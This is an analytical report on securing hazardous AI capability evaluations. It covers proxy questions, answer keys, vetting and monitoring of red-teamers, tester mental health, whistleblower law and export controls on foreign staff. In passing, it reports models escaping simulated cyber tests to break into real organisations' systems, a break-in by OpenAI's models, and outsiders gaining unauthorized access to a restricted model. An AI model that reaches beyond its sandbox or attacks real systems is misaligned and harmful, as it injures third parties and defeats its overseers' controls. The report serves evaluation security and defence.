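A proxy question is a harmless question that requires the same skill as a dangerous one. For example, a company that wants to know whether a model could solve problems in experiments with a pathogen could have a biologist ask it why a similar experiment with a harmless bacterium failed. With proxy questions, most of the question writers would never handle anything dangerous, and the company could vet them less deeply. It should still tell them what the test is for, since some may not want to contribute to it.

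A model's score on harmless proxy questions may not reflect how well it would do on the dangerous questions they stand in for. For example, if a developer has removed dangerous material from a model's training data, the model might do well on the proxies and badly on the real questions. A few well-vetted experts could check for this by giving both sets to several models and seeing whether the scores rise and fall together. They would have to repeat the check for each new kind of model.

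The answers to dangerous questions are usually more dangerous than the questions themselves, because a question reveals that a step can go wrong and the answer explains how to fix it. The company can therefore store the answer key separately and let graders open it one question at a time. If the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, software can mark it and no grader needs the key. Outside evaluators also have to consider that a laboratory with the key could train its next model on the answers, even by accident.

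### Two people for sensitive steps

Two-person approval means a system won't carry out a step until a second authorised person agrees. In the biology test, the company might require it for copying the full set of questions, opening an account on a helpful-only model, changing a score after marking, or releasing the report.

If one person in 1,000 is malicious and the system picks the approver at random, the requester and approver will both be malicious about one time in a million. But an approver who agrees to 90% of requests without reading them will stop at most 10% of the malicious ones. The company should keep the list of steps that need approval short, so that approvers have time to read each request. Having two graders mark each answer separately gives similar protection against false scores.

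A second person can also catch honest mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. One outside partner had built all four tests. The model was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Vetting the partner's staff would not have helped, because apparently nobody meant harm. A colleague might have found the problem by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment before the test started.

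### Controlled rooms and remote desktops

A remote desktop shows material on the tester's screen while the files stay on the company's server, so the tester can't copy a file but can still photograph the screen. A controlled room, where people leave their phones outside, makes photographing the screen much harder. Testers can still remember results under either arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues list similar measures from other industries, including on-site document rooms, escorts for visitors and accounts that expire automatically. They also point out that evaluators can study some of a model's internal workings through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of the model. Handing out copies is riskier. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

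In 2026 some outside evaluators began working inside the laboratories. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to test Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents for three weeks. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by its models. A laboratory can protect sensitive systems better in its own offices than over a remote connection, but visitors also overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to their task. The paper therefore suggests keeping visitors away from unrelated work, supervising them, limiting what they take off site and including cooling-off periods in their contracts.

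A chemist who lives abroad or cares for a child may be unable to spend three weeks in an office. The company could let her do less sensitive work on a remote desktop and use the room only for the few days of work that require it.

### RUSI's access-risk matrix

The choice of these measures depends on what a tester can access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to map which measures suit which kinds of access for outside evaluators. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and input from 39 experts.

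Their matrix compares eight kinds of access with eight risks. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means that the access helps, and a low one that it contributes little. Three of the rows show the range:

| Kind of access | Bypassing safeguards | Real-world attack | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
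| Asking the model questions | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Test data and results | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative because there is little public evidence about actual incidents. The ratings also fit hazardous evaluations imperfectly. Hurel and colleagues give test data a low rating for real-world attacks because they treat the data mainly as a guide to a model's weaknesses. That makes sense for a list of scores, but a biology answer key could help an attacker who never uses the model. The matrix also has a single row for querying a model, whether or not the model has its safeguards. A company that adopts the matrix should give answer keys and helpful-only models their own ratings.

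For evaluators, the report recommends screening staff, vetting outside organisations and setting access according to a person's clearance or the scope of the test. To prevent the use of stolen credentials, it recommends multifactor authentication, physical security keys and an assessment of the evaluator's own security before access begins. It doesn't specify how thorough the vetting should be or how to confirm who is at the keyboard, which a security key can't do because someone else could be using it.

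### Leaks and rented accounts

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable of cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum gained access the same day. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor to work out where the model was. The group then used the model regularly, though not for hacking, and Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor.

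If the report is right, this leak came through an outside evaluator, which Charnock and colleagues had thought unlikely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a security executive, David Lindner, who thinks that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". But the group apparently got in through a contractor's account, not through one of those companies. If that account had worked only for the models the contractor was currently testing, guessing the location of another model should not have given the group access to it.

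The breach at Mercor did not require an insider, because it came through malicious code that hackers had put into LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect to AI models (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking gang then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer questions about the gang's claims. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the stolen data may have included AI laboratories' training methods.

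Bindley (2026), in *USA*, counted at least seven class-action lawsuits accusing Mercor of exposing contractors' personal data, which allegedly included recorded interviews and facial biometrics. Those could help someone impersonate a vetted biologist. A vendor can limit such exposure by keeping each client's work separate and deleting tests and interview recordings once it no longer needs them.

Information can leak without a break-in. Hurel and colleagues cite a July 2025 Business Insider report that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained instructions on which websites workers could use when helping to train Anthropic's models.

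Other vendors may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Workers in low-income countries rent accounts registered in richer countries, where the pay is higher, and share the earnings with the owner. They use services that make their connection appear to come from a home in the country where the account is registered. When a reporter posing as an account owner advertised for workers, a man in Kenya showed him a Canadian account he had used the week before and said its owner gave him half the pay.

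Some of the people AlgorithmWatch contacted were probably lying. One seller took $100 for an account and never handed it over. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the platform catches at least some of these accounts. Outlier says every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, but a single check doesn't show who uses the account later. For hazardous evaluations, a vendor could require a short live video check at the start of each session, or have people work in a controlled room.

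Rented accounts can also spoil results. Futurism, summarising an Inc. investigation, reports that a Scale AI programme for Google in 2023 and 2024 was supposed to use experts, but some contributors submitted gibberish or incorrect information. Some who were caught came back by disguising their location. In a biology test, such contributors might mark a dangerous answer as wrong.

None of these accounts mentions CBRN test questions among the material exposed, though companies would have good reason not to announce it.

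### Vetted pools and bug bounties

A company that needs outsiders can admit a pool of vetted experts or offer a bounty to people who find weaknesses. OpenAI does both. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, vets cybersecurity researchers and gives them models that refuse less often. Hurel and colleagues note that the programme covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI's biology bounty pays people to defeat the safeguards, under a non-disclosure agreement.

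A company that uses a vetted pool of testers decides whom to trust before it gives them access to anything powerful. In a bounty, an entrant may create a dangerous prompt that defeats the safeguards, and the company learns about it only if the entrant reports it. A criminal might pay the entrant more for the prompt than the prize is worth. But a bounty can attract people with unusual methods whom nobody would have thought to recruit, and they can test a version of the model with its safeguards in place.

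A bounty is therefore a reasonable way to test safeguards, while a vetted pool is better for anything that needs a helpful-only model. Ordinary proxy questions are of little use in a bounty because they are harmless and don't trigger the safeguards. The company could instead choose questions that the model refuses but whose answers are in any textbook. It should confirm the identity of anyone who receives more sensitive questions.

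### What compartmentation costs

A biologist who sees only her own ten questions can't tell if a colleague has written nearly the same question, or if all six writers have neglected an important skill. She may also misjudge how hard the questions should be. A grader who works alone has nobody to correct a mistake or notice a false score. Having nobody who knows the material well enough to talk about what is frightening in it may also affect the grader's health.

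Working in pairs gives every writer someone who can check the work and discuss it. If the six biologists form three pairs, each person sees 20 questions instead of ten, so a leak could ruin a third of the test rather than a sixth. For most tests, the benefit seems worth the added risk.

Dividing the work can also make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose an attack plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Graders who each see one step will report a score of 90%, but if the errors are independent, the model gets the whole plan right only about 35% of the time. Steps that look fine separately may also not work together. Graders can underestimate the danger when several answers look harmless alone but are dangerous in combination.

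Outside evaluators face the same problem when a laboratory restricts what they can see. With too little access, they may miss a dangerous capability. During the investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

At least two people should read complete attempts, and they should be the most thoroughly vetted people on the project. If the company is testing a model made by someone else, or has a commercial reason to want a low score, one of the two should come from outside the company.

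## Monitoring staff without deterring them from seeking help

However carefully a company divides up a test, some testers will see material they could misuse, so the company needs to know what they do with it. But testers who know someone is watching them for signs of trouble may hide problems that a doctor could treat.

### What to watch and who should review it

In most industries, security staff mainly monitor files. They can see who opened, copied or moved a document, and such records eventually revealed the extent of Linwei Ding's thefts from Google. Just Security points out that an AI laboratory's internal models can also generate sensitive information that isn't in any file, so it recommends logging both people's prompts and the models' answers. These logs can deter misuse as well as reveal it, and the company can refer to them if it has to disclose a violation.

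| What the company can monitor | What it might reveal | Who should review it first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and model replies | Dangerous requests that have nothing to do with the assigned test | Software, then a vetted expert in the subject |
| File access | Someone opening or copying material their task doesn't require | Security staff |
| Changes in behaviour | Illness, a dispute at work or, rarely, preparation for harm | The person's manager, who should start by asking how they are |
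| Colleagues' reports | Things no log records, such as an approach by a stranger | Security staff for suspicious conduct, occupational health for worries about someone's health |

People who want the model released should not control the monitoring logs. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes a chemist's findings could search months of her prompts for a minor breach of the rules.

Ordinary misuse detection works badly for red-teamers. It flags people who ask a model about nerve agents or how to break into a browser, which is what the company pays red-teamers to do. If 20 of them each send 50 alarming prompts a day, the system will produce 1,000 alerts a day and the reviewers will soon stop reading them. If the company turns off alerts for red-teamers, it will stop watching the people with the most dangerous access.

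A better approach is to compare each session with the tester's assigned task. Before the session, the lead scientist records the subject, the model and the expected hours. Software then flags only activity that doesn't match this plan, such as a chemist asking about a virus or using the helpful-only model on a Sunday. Many of these alerts will also be innocent, because good red-teamers follow hunches. The tester should be able to note a change of plan in one sentence, and the reviewer should ask for an explanation before treating an alert as suspicious.

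This method can't detect a tester who misuses answers obtained through assigned work. A second expert could read a random sample of complete sessions, perhaps one in 20, and check whether the tester went further than the test required. But that expert would see some of the company's most dangerous material, so reviewers need the same vetting and exposure limits as red-teamers.

### Does monitoring make people behave better?

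Some of the best evidence for monitoring comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants owned by five firms that had bought software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft fell and productivity rose, mostly because staff changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. Revenue rose by about 7%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

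Other experiments are less favourable. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which those monitored by their employers were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Employers may simply monitor troublesome staff more closely, so the researchers also ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

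Thiel and colleagues think surveillance makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for the participants' actions. They cheated less when the administrator treated them with respect and paid the promised reward.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which 10% of participants stole something and monitoring had no effect on theft. Monitoring did make workers less punctual, apparently because they resented the distrust. It may do the most damage to the goodwill of honest people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes "conscience-driven" employees, who avoid cheating because they feel they owe their employer something. Strict monitoring may weaken that feeling.

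These results don't necessarily conflict. The restaurant software looked for one kind of misconduct that managers could punish, whereas Thiel's participants faced general surveillance.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 samples. Monitoring had no overall relationship with performance (r = -0.01) and was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11). In the 11 samples that measured counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources or deliberately working slowly, monitored staff did slightly more of it (r = 0.09).

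A correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the variation in misconduct between people. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory study, so much of the correlation could again come from employers monitoring staff who already misbehave. The correlation also varied considerably between studies. If the correlations are normally distributed with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in about three settings out of ten.

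How an employer uses the monitoring may matter more. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback on their performance, and -0.02 when it didn't. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, also found that workers had more positive attitudes when organisations monitored them more openly and less invasively.

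Nobody in these studies was guarding weapons information, and stealing from a till is quite different from selling a software flaw to a foreign government. The small average effects are a reason not to add webcams, keystroke counts or productivity scores, but they don't justify turning off the logs of a helpful-only model, which may be the only record of its answers to testers. The company should tell testers what it records, who reads the records and how long it keeps them, and should never use security logs to judge how fast someone works.

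Employers can also appeal to people's values. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) reports experimental evidence that telling gig workers about an organisation's values can reduce misconduct. This is encouraging for data vendors, whose annotators may never meet anyone from the company.

### Whether people feel supported

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University think security programs rely too much on control. They study "perceived organisational support", or how strongly employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly.

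*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) begins with three people who deliberately harmed their employers. It uses public sources to score each person from -2 to +2 on perceived support, engagement with the job and closeness to colleagues. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and closeness in only one. Two of the insiders stayed on fairly good terms with colleagues while betraying their organisation, so a tester's friendliness towards colleagues is weak evidence that the tester can be trusted.

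The researchers then surveyed one insider-threat professional at each of 23 organisations. Each estimated, on five-point scales, how supported employees felt and how often insiders committed cyber theft or sabotage. Organisations that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misbehaviour (slope -1.04, 95% confidence interval -2.71 to -0.41). The slope for fairness was smaller, at -0.35.

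This is weak evidence that support prevents insider harm. Each respondent estimated both numbers, so someone who dislikes their employer might rate it badly on both. Only 22% of respondents answered every question. The sample came from a group of professionals who already share information about insiders, and Moore and colleagues say the result can't be generalised to other organisations.

They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 employees. The simulated organisation had six insider incidents in 20 years, but only about three when employees became dissatisfied half as often and recovered 50% faster. However, the model assumes that attacks come from disgruntled employees, so it had to produce fewer attacks when fewer were disgruntled.

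A later article from the same research program, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, calls the wider evidence convincing. That seems too strong for serious insider crimes, since much of the research concerns ordinary misconduct. The article's recommendations are still sensible, because they would make the job better even if they prevented no leaks. Employers that monitor staff should also give them more say over their work, and those that punish rule-breaking should offer a confidential way to complain. Investigators should look for evidence that a suspect is innocent as well as evidence of guilt.

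### When a symptom is also a warning sign

If a red-teamer started sleeping badly, drinking more than usual and skipping lunch with his colleagues, a doctor would wonder whether he was depressed. An insider-threat analyst might see the same changes as stress and concerning behaviour, two steps on the critical path.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), which sets the rules for the most sensitive American nuclear jobs, treats the same signs as security matters. Supervisors must report concerns including alcohol problems, depression, moodiness and "the appearance of being under unusual stress". A red-teamer might show all of these because of what the company asked him to read. Nearly everyone who shows such signs will be harmless, as the base-rate calculation for vetting implies.

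Fewer people will ask for help if they can lose their jobs for it, just as soldiers disclosed fewer problems when their answers weren't anonymous. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides on clearances for the US defence department. Its *Fighting Mental Health Stigma* (2024) says that people with clearances fear losing them if they seek mental health care, but doesn't say how many.

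DCSA's figures suggest that the fear of losing a clearance for seeking treatment is greatly exaggerated. Between 2012 and 2023 the agency made 7,707,459 clearance decisions, of which 142,336 involved psychological concerns. DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025) reports that only 178 people received an adverse notice on psychological grounds alone, about one for every 800 of those 142,336 decisions. Another 1,165 people lost or failed to get a clearance because of psychological concerns combined with something else, such as money or conduct, but nobody lost one solely for seeking treatment.

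These numbers should reassure someone who is thinking about seeing a therapist, but they leave out people who withdrew their applications or who avoided treatment and so had nothing to report. They also don't show how many people kept their clearance only after an unpleasant investigation. Investigators may ask a clinician for an opinion, a summary of the records or the records themselves, and may send the person to a government-approved evaluator. A red-teamer could reasonably dread such an investigation even if he expected to keep his job.

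Clearance holders have to report some mental health matters to their security office, but not every visit to a therapist. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) lists court-ordered and in-patient care, findings of legal incompetence, certain diagnoses that may impair judgment, and any problem that holders think could affect their own judgment or reliability.

The nuclear program is stricter. People in it must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, so even a prescription for insomnia would count. They must also report colleagues whose behaviour suggests they may be unreliable. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they have to see the program's medical staff in person before resuming normal duties. The Code of Federal Regulations requires any doubt about someone's eligibility to be resolved in favour of security.

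Reports about treatment go to a doctor or psychologist, which is better than sending them to a security officer. But the doctor or psychologist must also assess whether the person is a security concern, so a patient has reason to be guarded. These rules may suit someone who handles a nuclear weapon, but for a biologist who grades written answers, they would probably discourage treatment without preventing much harm.

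### One red-teamer in two systems

Dana, a hypothetical chemist, has spent six weeks planning attacks with a helpful-only model. She has begun to picture one of them happening at her daughter's school. The thoughts horrify her and keep her awake, so she books a session with the company's counsellor.

In one company, clinical information goes to the security team. An analyst who has never met Dana reads "recurrent thoughts of chemical attack on school" in her counsellor's note. He suspends her account and searches her prompts, where he finds the weeks of questions about chemical attacks that her work required. Two security officers interview her and decide after three weeks that she is harmless. By then her contract has ended and her colleagues have guessed why she disappeared, so the next red-teamer who can't sleep tells nobody.

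In another company, the counsellor works for an independent provider and keeps the notes. The company has agreed a written threshold with the provider:

"Tell security only if you believe the person intends to harm others or misuse sensitive material, or that someone is pressuring them to do so. Insomnia, drinking, a diagnosis or unwanted thoughts of violence are not enough on their own."

Dana doesn't want to attack a school, so the counsellor doesn't tell security. With her agreement, the counsellor tells the manager, without giving a reason, that she should not work on attack planning for two weeks. Dana writes questions about failed experiments instead and starts treatment. If she had said that she planned to post a scenario online to force the company to act, the counsellor would have consulted a second clinician that day and, if both thought she meant it, called security. The law may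 also require clinicians to act on some threats, regardless of the company's threshold.

After treatment, the nuclear program separates information in a similar way. According to FindLaw's *Medical assessment process*, the person's own clinician sends the diagnosis and prognosis to the program's doctor, who tells the supervisor whether the person can return and in what capacity.

Keeping counselling notes from security could hide a psychiatric history like that of Bruce Ivins, the anthrax suspect, if someone dangerous never revealed an intention to do harm. But giving security the notes doesn't guarantee that it will learn more, because testers can stop talking to counsellors. Suppose 20% of troubled testers see a counsellor when security reads the notes, and 60% when it doesn't. If one of them is planning a leak and would admit it to a counsellor, security has a 20% chance of finding out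 when it reads the notes. It has a better chance without them as long as the counsellor recognises and reports more than a third of such admissions.

Those numbers are invented. A determined spy will avoid counsellors in either system, but the security team would still have its own evidence. It can investigate a copied file or an unusual Sunday session without knowing whether the tester takes antidepressants.

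Colleagues need the same two routes. Someone worried about Dana's sleep should be able to call occupational health, and someone who sees her photographing a screen should call security. People may be more willing to report a friend if doing so usually gets the friend help.

### Stepping away without punishment

Sometimes the company has to remove a tester's access before it knows what is wrong. Under the nuclear rules, temporary removal is a precaution, not a finding that someone is unfit. It is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits or to change the person's employment status. Managers must confirm the removal in writing within five business days.

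Contractors need a stronger promise, because they lose income as soon as the work stops. The company should still pay them for the hours it had scheduled. For a biologist who works 20 hours a week at $65 an hour, two weeks' pay is $2,600, a small expense for letting contractors admit to a problem without losing income.

A tester on medical leave should get access back when a clinician says she is fit, without having to prove her loyalty. If the company removes someone on suspicion, it should give written reasons and let them respond. In the nuclear program, managers must explain a permanent removal in writing, although they can withhold parts of the explanation. Counsel Stack's *Human Reliability Program* also describes reconsideration, a review hearing and an Office of Hearings and Appeals. An AI company could manage with one reviewer from outside both the project and the security team,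 who sees the full evidence and decides within two weeks. If the suspicion proves wrong, the company should delete it from the tester's personnel file so that it doesn't count against them at the next vetting.

### What testers can say, and who protects them

A confidentiality agreement can still deter testers from seeking help if they think it forbids them to mention their health. It should say plainly that they may talk to anyone about their pay, their conditions and how the work affects them, as long as they leave out the details they would keep from an ordinary counsellor. It should also let them report dangers to the authorities.

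California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly guarantees that last right. According to the text published by FindLaw, it forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model can create this risk, for example, by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, which many hazardous evaluations test for.

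The law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salaried red-teamer probably qualifies, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the boundary is unclear and that courts may have to settle it. The law protects other employees when they report a violation of the law, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

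Contractors generally have neither protection. Early drafts of SB 53 covered them, according to San Francisco Public Press, but the final amendment limited the protection to company employees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* lists consultants and external auditors among those left out. The Institute for Law & AI adds that outside evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation. A long-term, full-time contractor at one company might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but a virologist hired for a week would struggle to.

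Even when a company retaliates against an employee, the state can fine it at most $10,000 per violation. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform the board every quarter. The monthly updates would help testers who otherwise never learn whether anyone acted on a frightening result. A company could open the channel to contractors and outside evaluators, and promise in their contracts not to end or refuse work because of a report made in good faith. It should also keep its monitoring software off the channel and the counsellor's booking page, since a log of visits would reveal the people it had promised to protect.

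## Vetting foreign nationals and people with foreign ties

Vetting and monitoring are hardest to apply fairly to people with family abroad, and some of them are the best testers a company could find. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model reveals more about chemical weapons in Persian than in English. It needs a chemist who can tell whether a Persian answer would work and who knows the terms and abbreviations that chemists in Iran use, which people mostly learn by studying there.

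The best candidate might be Shirin, a hypothetical chemist who grew up in Isfahan and earned her degree in Tehran. She later became a Canadian citizen and now works in San Francisco on a temporary visa. She calls her mother every week, visits every other year and exchanges papers with old classmates. These contacts keep her technical Persian current, but nearly all of them would count against her in a security review. An American who learned Persian at university would raise fewer questions but might miss a danger that Shirin would notice immediately.

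### Deemed exports and the arms rules

American law restricts what a company can show Shirin, regardless of her loyalty. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial technology with military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to Shirin in San Francisco is a deemed export to Canada, the country where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* counts a conversation or a look at a screen as a release.

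According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, green-card holders and "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees, so it doesn't apply to everyone born abroad. Employers sometimes forget this. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of citing export rules to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

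According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, an employer needs a licence only if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national and would need a licence to send the same technology to that person's home country. Each application covers one person and includes a passport, a visa, a résumé and a letter of explanation. The bureau's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* gives three conditions for approval: export policy must allow the technology to go to the home country, the risk of diversion must be acceptable, and the employer must accept the licence's conditions. An evaluator with less than a week to test a model would need to have the licence already.

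The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data, and are stricter about nationality than the EAR. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, releasing technical data to a foreign person under ITAR counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Shirin therefore counts as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR. Just Security notes that the State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. The department has the same policy for Iranians.

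One part of ITAR covers employees' foreign contacts as well as their nationality. eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lets foreign companies that lawfully hold American defence technology share it with employees of other nationalities without separate approval if the employees have a clearance from the host government. Otherwise, the company must get a non-disclosure agreement and screen the employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. Such contacts include regular travel, a home or income there, business relationships, and continuing contact with the country's agents, brokers or nationals.

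Under this rule, nationality alone doesn't bar anyone, but an employee with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. On a literal reading, Shirin's weekly call to her mother is continuing contact with an Iranian national. Most people who grew up in Iran would fail the test for the same reason, so a company that applies it mechanically will in practice exclude people by origin.

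The exemption doesn't apply to American employers, but Just Security recommends that AI laboratories borrow its test when they vet foreign staff. The test could help a laboratory decide whom to trust, but it wouldn't remove the need for a licence.

Companies usually manage this through a technology control plan, a document that states who may receive controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. For Shirin, the plan might specify which models her account can access, which rooms she can enter, and who checks the logs of her prompts and the model's answers.

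### How a test question can lead to an export

Hazardous evaluations are hard to fit into such a plan because the controlled information may not exist until someone asks for it. Under the EAR, "technology" means roughly the information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include many chemicals, pathogens and types of laboratory equipment. If Shirin asks a helpful-only model why a reaction involving a controlled chemical keeps failing, and the model gives her an unpublished solution, the company may have made an export by letting her read it.

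If the model had only repeated a textbook, there would normally be no problem, because the regulations generally exempt published information. So the company is most likely to break the law when Shirin finds the dangerous capabilities it hired her to look for. It also cannot always tell beforehand whether an answer would fall under the EAR or the stricter ITAR. Just Security therefore expects that laboratories may have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain CBRN evaluations, while letting them use the models for other work.

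It also matters who gives information to whom. Shirin can write questions and answers from her own knowledge, since nobody is releasing anything to her. But showing her an American colleague's answer key or the model's reply would release information to her. A company could have her write the Persian questions and explain the terminology while a permanent resident or citizen reads the most hazardous replies. But if that reader's Persian is poor, the company loses much of what it wanted from her.

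### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted access to two models regardless of what their answers contained. Anthropic received a letter on 12 June requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for all its customers.

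An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. Reuters saw the letter and reported in the Miami Herald that it gave a broader reason: officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

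The order could have stopped a lot of safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and its British staff would have needed a licence to continue. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned customers that foreign contractors might also reach a controlled model through a company's internal tools. A data vendor with annotators in several countries would have had the same problem.

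On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with some trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could apparently use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

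The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government. S&P Global (2026) called the reversal partial, but Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models.

The order's legal basis was questionable. For years, BIS had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. According to Mayer Brown, the department's claim of authority to control a model and remote access to it is novel. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need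 one.

There is still no general rule on foreign staff. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing advanced models, and warned that companies now knew BIS could limit a model's distribution if they ignored the voluntary process. In November, BIS repealed most of an unenforced 2025 rule, including the export classification for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The repeal removes one way of controlling a model, but leaves in place the power behind the June letter and the ordinary rules on controlled technology. A laboratory that relies on foreign testers should therefore know in advance which of them it could replace immediately.

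### Britain and the European Union

British and EU law have no general deemed-export rule. A laboratory in London can normally show controlled technology to an Iranian colleague in the same room without an export licence. The main exception is for weapons of mass destruction. A company may need a licence even for a transfer within the country if it knows that someone may use the technology in a programme to make such weapons abroad. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation also covers some technical assistance to visitors who live outside the EU, whatever their nationality.

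Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires students and researchers from most countries to get a certificate before they can work on certain sensitive subjects. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. For security clearances, British officials put more weight on residence than on nationality. They generally expect about five years in the UK for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because they can't easily check someone's history abroad.

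An employer that turned Shirin down for being Iranian would also have to justify it, because Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race. The Act allows exceptions for national security only if they are proportionate.

### Linguists at the FBI

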